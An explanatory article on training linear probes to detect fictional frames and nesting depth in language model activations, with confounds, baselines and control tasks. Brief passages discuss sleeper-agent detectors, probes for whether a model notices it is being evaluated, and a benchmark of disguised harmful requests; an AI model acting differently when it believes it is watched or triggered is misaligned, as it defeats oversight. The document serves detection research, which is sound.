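# Linear probes for fictional context and nesting depth in language models

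## What is a fiction probe, and what would it have to detect?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. A fiction probe is a linear probe that predicts whether the passage a language model is processing belongs to a story or to a plain statement of fact. Training data contains both kinds of text, often in the same words. "The king is dead" can be a news report, a line in a play or the start of a thought experiment. Human readers usually keep track of which it is, and of which story they are in when a character in a novel begins to tell a story of her own. Fiction probes are one way to test whether a model's activations carry the same two pieces of information.

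### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward network (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's example of attention, the starting vector for "bat" may carry features of both sport and animals, and the animal features may drop out if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into probabilities for the next token.

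Both parts of a layer add to the vector and leave the old value in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the sum after attention has made its contribution. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, and in a mid-sized model it has several thousand coordinates.

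In a model that predicts the next token, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the text before it. The activation at the first word of an unannounced story therefore can't contain the information that a story has begun, but the activation at the last token of the passage can. The same sentence, such as "Ice has closed the channel", may also produce different activations after a newspaper dateline and after "Once upon a time", and a fiction probe depends on such a difference.

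Researchers use linear probes because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Projecting an activation onto that direction then measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, which covers only some concepts, but many counterexamples to the strong version, which covers all of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether "this is a story" is one of the linear concepts.

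### Building the probe

To build a fiction probe, a researcher first collects labelled passages, for example 500 from inside stories (label 1) and 500 from factual prose (label 0). The researcher then runs the model on each passage and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token position.

The choice of token can change what a probe detects. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes to separate true from false statements in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They first swapped activations between prompts to see which ones affected the model's true-or-false answer, then chose to read activations from the punctuation mark at the end of the statement, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they used the final word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true.

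The standard probe is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the passage comes from a story. When w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5, and when it is 2, p is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b so that the estimates fit the labels as closely as possible.

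A cheaper method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the story passages, averages those of the factual passages, and subtracts:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

This is the difference-in-means direction, and the score of a new passage is θ·h. Marks and Tegmark explain why this method and logistic regression can find different directions. As an invented example, suppose activations had only two coordinates. Being inside a story adds (1, 0), and tense adds either plus or minus (0.6, 0.8), with each sign equally common in both stories and factual prose. The difference in means is then (1, 0), which is the effect of being in a story. Logistic regression instead converges toward (0.8, −0.6), because tense has no effect along that direction and the two classes separate cleanly. It classifies better here, but its direction reflects less accurately how the model represents fiction.

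The last step is to test the probe on texts that were not used to fit it. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on a random 80% of a dataset and tested them on the other 20%, then on datasets with different topics and sentence structures. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Such transfer is much harder to explain away than a high score on held-out text from the training dataset.

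Accuracy is the share of passages that the probe labels correctly. It is misleading when the classes are unequal. If 90% of the test set is factual prose, a probe that labels every passage "not a story" scores 90%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen story passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen factual one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three story passages score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three factual ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The story passage has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe labels four of the six passages correctly, so its accuracy is 67%.

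A fiction probe with a score in the nineties would be unremarkable, because published scores for related concepts are often high. Keller and Eisenmann cite a truth classifier that reached 94% accuracy, after some pre-processing, on the layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B. Barez and colleagues describe a difference-in-means detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. The detector reached an AUROC above 99% even when its direction came from prompts that had little to do with the hidden behaviour, such as an assistant answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous.

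### Four kinds of frame

Stories are one of several devices by which people put words on a page without standing behind them. A frame is a stretch of text whose content the outermost speaker does not assert as fact. Four kinds matter here:

- a story, as in "Oren had kept the lighthouse for eleven winters";
- a hypothetical, as in "Suppose the bridge had closed at noon";
- a quotation, as in the minister's words in: The minister said, "The bridge is safe";
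- a simulation, where the text stands as the output of a person or machine that the writer imitates, as in "Act as a departures board. York, platform 4, 09:12", in which the second sentence is the simulated part.

They suspend assertion in different ways. Someone who quotes the minister asserts only that the minister said those words, even if the words are true and she agrees with them. Someone who says "if the bridge had closed, the lorries would have come through town" asserts that one event would have led to the other, but not that either happened. Only the story is fiction in the everyday sense, so a probe trained on stories may not respond to the other three.

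Presence is the yes-or-no property of being inside at least one frame, of whatever kind.

### Falsehood, narrativity and implausibility

Although dictionaries oppose fiction to fact, philosophers have mostly stopped defining fiction as falsehood, which suggests that a fiction probe would have to detect something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out that this definition would count any physics textbook with a mistake in it as fiction. The definition would also exclude some novels. A historical novelist might invent scenes that, by a coincidence unknown to her, happened exactly as she wrote them, and her book would still be fiction. Friend, in *Imagining Fact and Fiction*, adds that many works of fiction refer to real people and places, and that false information in a newspaper article does not make the article fiction.

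Confusing fiction with falsehood is a practical danger for probing because language models seem to have a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows in a one-layer toy model how this separation can arise when true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones. If the stories in a dataset contain more false sentences than the factual prose does, a "fiction" probe may have found only the truth direction.

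Narrativity is the degree to which a text has agents, ordered events and a described world. It is distinct from fictionality, since a memoir is highly narrative but not fiction, while an encyclopedia entry about an invented mineral is fiction with almost no narrative. Narrativity is also hard to label. In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of stories inside argumentative texts, seven trained annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 on what counts as a story, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Much of the disagreement was between two camps of annotators, with kappas of 0.50 and 0.61 within them, so a probe trained on one camp's labels would reflect that camp's idea of a story.

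Finally, a fiction probe could be detecting implausibility instead. Dragons are improbable, but most realistic novels consist of highly probable sentences, and true news can be very strange. To address the same problem with truth probes, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of 10,000 non-factual texts that end in either the token a model rated most likely or the one it rated hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did worse than chance on the true/false datasets where probable text tends to be false. For example, the largest LLaMA-2 model rates "France" the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Their truth probes therefore could not have been measuring likelihood alone. A fiction probe needs a comparable check that uses plausible fiction and implausible facts.

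Most current accounts hold that what makes a text fiction lies outside the text. For the philosopher John Searle, a text is fiction because its author pretends to assert things without meaning to deceive. Kendall Walton argued that it is fiction because it functions as a prop in a game of make-believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no feature of style or syntax that reliably marks fiction, since writers of fiction and nonfiction can imitate each other. The underlying contrast is probably very old, as all human communities seem to separate what people mean seriously from playful pretence, according to *Fictional vs. Factual Narration* in the Living Handbook of Narratology. But a language model has only the text, so its activations can at best carry an estimate, based on clues, of whether the text is fiction.

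Some labels also require a decision. In 1980 the *Washington Post* printed "Jimmy's World", an article by Janet Cooke that won a Pulitzer Prize, which she returned because she had invented much of the content. Under the definition of a frame given above, the article is assertion and its label is 0, because Cooke presented it as fact, though some philosophers call it fiction in disguise. Conversely, Searle noted that some sentences in novels, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, look like serious assertions by the author. A dataset that labels every token of a novel 1 will mislabel those sentences.

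### Counting depth

Frames can contain frames. The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Narrative Levels* (2014) compares the result to Russian dolls and cites the pattern "Scheherazade tells that Jaafar tells that the tailor tells that…" from the *Arabian Nights*. Nesting depth is the number of frames open at a given token. For a token at position t,

depth(t) = frames opened up to t − frames closed up to t

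and presence is 1 wherever depth is at least 1. Inside a story the test for a new frame is the same one, applied a step further down: a frame opens where the current narrator stops vouching for the content in turn. The short text below, which runs on from sentence to sentence, goes up to depth 3 and comes down again.

| Sentence | Frames open | Depth | Frames opened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. My sister teaches at a school in Leeds. | none | 0 | 0 |
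| 2. On Friday she read her class a short story. | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Oren had kept the lighthouse for eleven winters. | story | 1 | 1 |
| 4. In the evenings he worked on a play. | story | 1 | 1 |
| 5. The queen sends for her pilot, who brings bad news. | story, play | 2 | 2 |
| 6. "Ice has closed the channel." | story, play, quotation | 3 | 3 |
| 7. Oren put down his pen and trimmed the lamp. | story | 1 | 3 |
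| 8. The bell rang before my sister reached the ending. | none | 0 | 3 |
| 9. Suppose it had rung ten minutes later. | hypothetical | 1 | 4 |

Between sentences 6 and 7 the quotation and the play both close, and depth falls from 3 to 1. No punctuation marks the end of the play, so a reader has to infer it from Oren's name and the pen. The last column, which counts the frames opened so far, never falls. Sentences 3, 7 and 9 all have depth 1, but their counts are 1, 3 and 4. A probe that tracked this count would look like a depth probe on any text whose frames open but never close. Depth and count differ far more in Boccaccio's *Decameron*, where the storytellers take turns at the same level, so depth inside the tales stays the same while the count climbs towards a hundred.

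Narrative theory does not settle every label. The critic Gérard Genette, who introduced the term "narrative levels", tied a new level to a new act of narration. A character's dream fits his scheme badly because it changes the world without changing the narrator, but under the vouching rule it opens a frame. Grammar does not settle the labels either. The Living Handbook of Narratology rejects "Hamlet knew that his father had been murdered" as a case of narrative embedding, although one clause sits inside another. Depth does not change under the vouching rule either, because the narrator vouches for the murder. Some tales never close their outer frame. In metalepsis, a narrator may enter her own story. *Metalepsis* (Pier, 2016) describes the device as a deliberate transgression between the world of the telling and the world of the told. Tokens in such a passage have no single correct depth,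 so they are best left out of a dataset.

### Three separate claims

People who say that a model "knows it is in a story" may mean any of the following:

1. Presence is decodable: a linear probe can tell tokens inside a frame from tokens outside all frames.
2. Depth is decodable beyond presence: among tokens that are already inside a frame, a linear probe can tell depth 1 from depth 2 and depth 3.
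3. The model uses presence or depth: the information affects what the model goes on to write.

A probe can get a respectable depth score by detecting only whether a fictional frame is present. On the nine sentences in the table, a probe that detects presence perfectly but has no other information about depth would do best by predicting 0 outside every frame and 1.5, the average depth of the framed sentences, everywhere else. Those predictions account for 56% of the variance in the depth labels (R² = 0.56), but none of the variance among the six framed sentences. A depth score over a whole dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects depth unless the researchers also report the score within frames. Even a probe that seems to detect presence may be relying on passage length or the word "story", if either one predicts the label.

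Being able to decode information from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that many properties can be read out linearly from any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one. In their simulation, a probe recovered two underlying variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 random features. Their mathematical argument does not depend on the type of input, but their experiments on real networks used image models, so how large the effect is in language models remains an open question.

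Marks and Tegmark found that two of their truth probes for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had very similar accuracy on the same test statements. When they added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements, the difference-in-means direction moved the model's verdict 77% of the way to its usual verdict on true statements, while the logistic regression direction moved it 13% of the way.

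## Could such a probe succeed on length, genre words and format alone?

A fiction probe could score very well without detecting fiction, because novels and factual prose differ in many ways that a program can count. Long before large language models existed, Kessler, Nunberg and Schütze used such counts to sort texts by genre in *Automatic Detection of Text Genre*. They used 55 surface cues, features that a program can extract without understanding the text, such as the number of question marks, the variation in sentence length and terms of address like "Mr." Their classifiers averaged 77.0% correct with these cues and 77.5% with cues that required grammatical tagging. Fiction was among the genres they recognised best.

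### Recognising fiction from word categories

More recent classifiers do much better. In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024), Piper and Zhou used a program to assign words to 40 broad categories of meaning, called supersenses. "Eyes" and "hand" counted as body nouns, for example, and "smiled" as a body verb. They divided the count in each category by the length of the text and gave the resulting frequencies to a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. These frequencies contain no information about word order and don't distinguish one body noun from another.

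They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts labelled fiction that are fiction) and recall (the share of the fiction that the classifier finds). A perfect score is 1.

| Fiction | Non-fiction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,934 books published since 2001 | 627 books published since 2001 | 0.973 |
| 1,025 of those books, told in the first person | 229 memoirs | 0.964 |
| 900 of those books, told in the third person | 193 biographies | 0.987 |
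| 2,500 pages from the HathiTrust digital library | 2,500 pages from the same library | 0.886 |

The first three comparisons contain far more fiction than non-fiction, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. If the scores are for the fiction class, a classifier that labelled every book fiction would get 0.86 in the first row and 0.90 in the second. It would get only 0.67 on the balanced HathiTrust sample, so 0.886 on single pages of older print is a stronger result than it looks. The differences also seem stable over time, since a classifier trained on HathiTrust pages from 1825 to 1875 reached 0.903 on later pages.

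In the contemporary books, the word categories that most strongly indicated fiction were verbs of perception, nouns for body parts and verbs of physical contact. Piper and Zhou conclude that fiction stands out for its focus on what characters' bodies do and feel. A model can pick this up from very little text. When they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on short passages from the contemporary books, it reached an F1 of 0.80 from one sentence and 0.90 from five.

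These scores are a baseline for fiction probes, because a language model's activations carry at least some information about the words it has just read. A probe that scores 0.97 on novels and non-fiction books has only matched the result from 40 word-category frequencies, so its score is not evidence that the model represents the text as fiction. The word categories also separate first-person novels from memoirs with a score of 0.964, even though memoirs match these novels in grammatical person and are about as narrative.

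Piper and Zhou also tested whether their classifiers would recognise stories by GPT-4. They asked it for ordinary short stories, and for disguised ones with many historical dates, social groups instead of individual characters and no descriptions of bodies. A classifier trained on pages from contemporary books recognised 67.5% of the ordinary stories and none of the disguised ones. One trained on folk tales and non-fiction books recognised 100% of the ordinary stories and 99.5% of the disguised ones. Piper and Zhou think GPT-4's default model of a story comes from the folk tale. The second classifier may instead have labelled any unfamiliar text fiction, which would also have produced high scores because the test sets contained only stories. In either case, the classifier trained on contemporary books had learned features of one kind of fiction. These results are compatible with the philosophical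 view that no feature of style reliably marks fiction, since such features are common in fiction but a writer can leave them out.

### How the cues get into a dataset

A confound is a property that varies with the label, so a probe can score well by detecting it instead of the labeled property. At least seven confounds can occur in a fiction dataset, often several at once.

Length is the simplest of these cues. If the fictional passages come from a collection of short stories and the facts are single sentences from an encyclopedia, length almost determines the label. A linear probe can easily read related quantities from a model's activations. *How Much is Left?* (2026), for example, describes a single linear layer that uses them to predict how much of the model's answer is still to come. How well length predicts the label depends on the dataset. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its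 Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that length alone separated harmful from harmless instructions in one published dataset with an AUROC of 0.80, but separated test questions from user requests in another with an AUROC of only 0.60.

Genre words such as "story", "chapter" or "once upon a time" appear in titles, first lines and the instructions around a passage. Work on other concepts suggests that a few telling words can predict a label well. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), weighted word counts alone, without any activations, detected toxic text and jailbreak attempts with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. A probe trained on activations may rely on the same words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a toxicity probe's score back through the model and finds that two first-layer features carry most of the signal that the analysis could attribute to individual features. One feature behind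 a sentiment probe responded to words of praise even within proper names. A fiction probe could likewise respond to "story" in "the lead story on the evening news".

Novels are mostly in the past tense and full of "I", "you" and "she", while reference works tend to use the present tense and the third person. Kessler and colleagues had already linked narrative to past-tense verbs, and *Linguistic Features of Genre and Method Variation in Translation* (2017) lists personal pronouns among the marks of fiction in German. Modal verbs may matter too. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares a BERT model trained on Wikipedia with one trained on Wikipedia and novels. On held-out Wikipedia text, the second model predicted slightly fewer hidden words correctly overall (63% against 65%) but did better on words like "you" and "could".

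Dialogue adds quotation marks and very short paragraphs. *Beyond Bags of Words* (2018) splits 17 novels into 48,511 paragraphs, many of which are a single sentence of reported speech. This is especially a problem for a probe that reads the last token of a passage. If many stories in the dataset end with speech, their last token is a closing quotation mark, and the probe can read the label from the token itself. Speech also adds a level of nesting, so quotation marks are also a cue to depth.

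A prompt template is the fixed wording and layout in which a researcher presents the passages. Putting "Continue this story:" before every fictional passage and "Summarise this article:" before every factual one would be an obvious mistake, but templates can also differ in less visible ways, such as line breaks, headings or where the passage ends.

The topics in each class depend on where its texts come from. In Piper and Zhou's comparison of folk tales with older non-fiction, the two strongest signs of a folk tale were words for plants and words for animals. A probe trained on those texts might classify fables correctly but also label a gardening manual as fiction.

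The last confound is who wrote the text. Researchers often get their stories from a chatbot and their factual texts from Wikipedia, so a probe could tell the two apart by detecting machine-written text. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) plots the activations of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on human-written and machine-written Wikipedia text. The two groups overlapped in the first layer, but from about layer 6 onwards a straight line could separate them. Probes came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 training texts.

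These probes also worked on kinds of text they had not seen. Trained on Reddit posts, Yelp reviews or news articles, they averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on academic writing. Quaremba and colleagues don't claim to have found a universal direction for machine-written text, but the transfer they found could still mislead a researcher testing a fiction probe. If all the stories come from a chatbot, the probe could succeed on new topics by detecting machine-written text rather than fiction. Light editing is risky too, because the machine-text probe's score rose with the amount of AI editing in a human text. Using a chatbot to shorten only the stories could remove the difference in length but introduce a new confound.

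A probe that responds to these cues isn't necessarily wrong, since the text is the model's only evidence. But a representation of fictional status should persist when one cue is removed and others still indicate the same status, and it should change when the status changes but the usual cues don't. Datasets in which the cues always occur together can't test either property.

### A probe that learned the template

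The clearest demonstration of the problem comes from probes for evaluation awareness rather than fiction. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it for real work, and several research groups have trained probes to detect it. Their test prompts usually come from benchmarks, which have a rigid layout, and their deployment prompts come from logs of user conversations, which don't. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the layout separately from whether the prompt was a test or deployment prompt, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

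She built a crossed dataset, in which each context (evaluation or deployment) appears in each format (benchmark or free-form). The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, she had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For free-form evaluation prompts, she used the first turn of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

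The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the raw ShareGPT requests a median of 113, so a probe could have separated them by length. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and matched each bin with an equal number of ShareGPT requests of similar length, which gave her 1,076 prompts of each kind.

She then trained two logistic regression probes on the activation at the last token. She used only benchmark questions and ShareGPT requests for the standard probe, as in earlier work, and all four kinds of prompt for the paired probe. The table gives the share of each kind that the probes labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

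| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first turns | evaluation | free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | deployment | free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests, rewritten | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe labelled prompts by their format in every row. It was almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt it had trained on and almost always wrong on the other two. Length can't explain this, since the training prompts were matched for length. A formal tone can't explain it either, because when Devbunova had the ShareGPT requests rewritten in academic language but left them free-form, the standard probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation". The result was nearly the same at every layer she reports, from 8 to 31.

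The probe was sensitive to layout. Some of the rewritten questions contained leftovers such as a filled-in "Answer:" field. The standard probe labelled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation" before Devbunova removed these leftovers, and 94–95% afterwards. Testing the probe only on the uncleaned rewrites would have led to a large underestimate of its dependence on format.

The study is limited to linear probes on one model of modest size, and two of the four cells are stand-ins. A single opening line from a dialogue test is barely an evaluation, and a user wouldn't send a request forced into multiple-choice form. The standard probe's failure is still hard to dispute, because this finding depends only on the assumption that changing the layout of the rewritten requests did not turn them into evaluations.

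Devbunova's conclusion from the paired probe, that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label, is much less secure. The probe could have learned to recognise the sources instead, by their topics for instance, because each source has only one label. All prompts from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual are labelled "evaluation", and all prompts from ShareGPT are labelled "deployment", whether or not they were rewritten. The probe could also have used length, since Devbunova matched lengths only for the main contrast and MuTual turns are shorter than the other prompts. It could have used signs of machine writing too, since only the rewritten requests are machine-written. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so the test results can't distinguish these explanations.

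Another of her results makes it more plausible that a probe was recognising sources. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests. Although these are evaluation prompts, the paired probe labelled none of them "evaluation". A probe that had learned context in general should have given at least some of them that label. However, the prompts read like requests from a malicious user, so a model might reasonably treat them as real. A better test would leave a whole source out of training, or use sources that contribute prompts to both classes.

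### Remedies, and what each one rules out

The simplest precaution is to train a classifier on the same labels using only the text. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than spurious correlations.

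Their baselines were too weak to support that conclusion. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, on the same 400 test items and got an AUROC of 0.993. Half of the items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and half are real user requests, so words such as "choices" indicated a test and words such as "write" and "message" indicated deployment. As Noël points out, this doesn't show that counting words beats the probe, because only the classifier was trained on labels from these items. But any direction that correlates with format will separate the items to some extent, so the probe's score of 0.816 is weak evidence for evaluation awareness.

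*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this precaution a rule, counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats the strongest baseline that has no access to activations, and reporting the difference as the result. Applying the rule can shrink a result considerably. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that sorts texts into ten emotions was right 63.6% of the time. That is 53 percentage points better than a probe trained on shuffled labels, but only 9 points better than a classifier using weighted word counts, which reached 54.6%. The margin was wider in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), where a probe that sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require reached 90%, against 73% for word counts.

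If a probe beats a classifier based on word counts, vocabulary and length can't fully explain its accuracy. Word order, syntax or layout still could, so a fiction probe should also be compared with a stronger text classifier, such as the fine-tuned BERT that got an F1 of 0.80 from single sentences. If the probe only matches the word-count classifier, the model may still represent fiction, because the dataset may be too easy to reveal a difference.

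A stronger control is to remove these cues by using matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built its probes from 16 pairs in which one prompt tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it it is talking to an AI evaluator. Neither ShareGPT nor MMLU was used, so the resulting direction can't reflect a difference between those datasets. In each of six models, the direction from the best layer separated user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Those test prompts still came from different sources, so their format and topic may have contributed to the score.

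Pairs can also share a cue in the wording that distinguishes their two versions. Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to announce deployment, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text with both announcements in each pair. Two directions built from the same pair of announcements but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions built from different pairs of announcements. A fiction probe trained on "The following is a short story" may likewise find a direction specific mostly to that sentence.

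Crossed designs keep a cue in the data but make it useless for predicting the label. Devbunova's dataset does this for format, but not for source. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) introduces GoalFrameBench, a dataset for studying attempts to disguise harmful requests. It crosses the goal of a request with its framing, so some prompts share a goal but differ in framing, and others share a framing but differ in goal. A crossed design controls only for the cues its author thought of, and each new cue with two values doubles the number of combinations the dataset must cover.

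Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe itself has learned the task with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words with their part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "love" might always be a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Success on the random labels can only come from memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

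selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on parts of speech, but the network was much better at memorising the random labels.

Control tasks rule out memorisation, but they don't rule out confounds such as length. Suppose every story in a dataset is longer than every factual passage. A probe that reads only length could score close to 100%. The same probe would do poorly on random labels, which have no connection with length, so its selectivity would be high. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity shows a representation genuinely encodes the target property, but this claim is too strong for a fiction probe.

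A control can test for a known confound if its labels still depend on that confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position is a confound. In one control, all activations from the same position get the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only from position. In another, the real labels are shuffled among activations from the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. To adapt the second control for fiction, a researcher would shuffle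 the labels among passages of similar length. If a probe does almost as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, it was relying mostly on length.

Shuffled labels also help establish what counts as a low score. Many studies test every layer and report the best one, and with 30 layers to choose from, even a meaningless direction will look better than chance. Noël reanalysed published evaluation-awareness scores for four models, measured as the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer. Directions built from the same activations with randomly flipped labels reached between 70% and 116% of the published values. In two of the eight comparisons, the meaningless directions scored higher than the real one.

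Finally, a probe should be tested on templates and sources that were not in its training data. Devbunova's standard probe failed this test. Success on a new template rules out dependence on the old one, but the two templates may share a cue that the probe relies on, such as length or machine authorship.

### A matched set for fiction

These remedies are easier to apply to fiction than to evaluation awareness, because a single sentence can determine whether the next one is fiction. For example, the target sentence "The ferry left at noon with forty people aboard" can follow any one of four lead-ins.

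| Lead-in | Status of the ferry sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All of this story is invented. | fiction | 1 |
| None of this story is invented. | fact | 0 |
| All of this story is real. | fact | 0 |
| None of this story is real. | fiction | 1 |

The probe reads the activation at the full stop after "aboard". The target sentence is identical in all four passages, so the probe can't use its topic, tense, person or punctuation to predict the label. The word "story" also appears in all four passages. "All", "None", "invented" and "real" each appear once with label 1 and once with label 0, so any difference in length between "invented" and "real" is also balanced across the labels.

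A bag-of-words classifier has an AUROC of 0.5 on this set, no better than chance, whatever weights it uses. Let a be the weight for having "All" in place of "None", and b the weight for having "invented" in place of "real". The two fictional passages then score a + b and 0, and the two factual ones score a and b. If a and b are both positive, a + b is higher than both factual scores and 0 is lower than both, so the fictional passage scores higher in two of the four comparisons. Other values of a and b give the same AUROC. Accuracy is a less reliable measure here, because with a = b = 1 and a cut-off at 1.5 the classifier labels three of the four passages correctly.

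A researcher would repeat the set with "report" in place of "story", so that the genre word varies independently of the label, and would use two layouts, such as a plain paragraph and an entry under a date. That makes 16 versions for each target sentence, so 200 target sentences would give 3,200 passages. The target sentences should include both true and false statements about facts the model can recall correctly, so that truth can't stand in for the label. Either people or a single chatbot should write all of them.

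The probe could still succeed by memorising the lead-ins. There are only eight, counting both nouns, and an activation with thousands of coordinates may have room for all of them. An ordinary control task with random labels would be a poor comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to Hewitt and Liang's controls on similar grounds, because the best solution to them is pure memorisation and they may not resemble natural language. A fairer control has the same structure as the real task but a meaningless label. The label could be 1 for "All" with "story" and for "None" with "report", for example, and 0 for the other two combinations. If the probe learns this label as well as the real one, it is reading combinations of words.

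Some further passages would test whether the probe responds to an announcement of invention only when it applies to the sentence about the ferry. After "All of yesterday's story was invented", the ferry sentence is a plain assertion, so its label is 0. A probe that gives it a high score is detecting talk about invention, and would probably also give a high score to a newspaper article on the Janet Cooke affair.

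The next test should change the wording. A probe trained on "invented" and "real" should still work when the lead-in is "I made all of this up" or "All of this happened to me". It should then distinguish pages of first-person novels from pages of memoirs, with no label to mark the fiction and no author who appears in the training data. Those pages again contain the full set of surface cues, and Piper and Zhou's 0.964 for whole books shows how informative such cues can be. A word-category classifier would need to run on the same pages, and only the probe's margin over it would count in the probe's favour.

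## Is there a linear signal for stories and fictional content?

Nobody tells a language model during training which documents are fiction. The model only learns to predict the next token, so we should expect it to represent whether a document is fiction only if this improves its predictions. There is a fairly detailed argument that models learn to represent truth for this reason, and part of it may also apply to fiction.

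### Why prediction might produce a signal

Ravfogel and colleagues base their toy model of truth directions on what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements in natural text tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. For example, a page that describes the moon landing as a hoax is more likely than most pages to also describe the Earth as flat. A model that has detected the first falsehood can therefore predict the next claim better if it carries forward one bit indicating whether the document is reliable.

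They checked the premise on MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators judged the factuality of every event mentioned. Among the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If certain-false mentions occurred independently, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, so one certain-false mention roughly doubles the chance that another mention in the same article is certain-false, from about 2% to about 4%.

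This support is weaker than it sounds. Labels of this kind, which follow an earlier corpus called FactBank, record how a text presents an event. "The strike did not take place" contains an event labeled certain-false, but the sentence may well be true. The figures show that events reported as not happening tend to appear together in news articles, which isn't quite the same as false statements appearing together.

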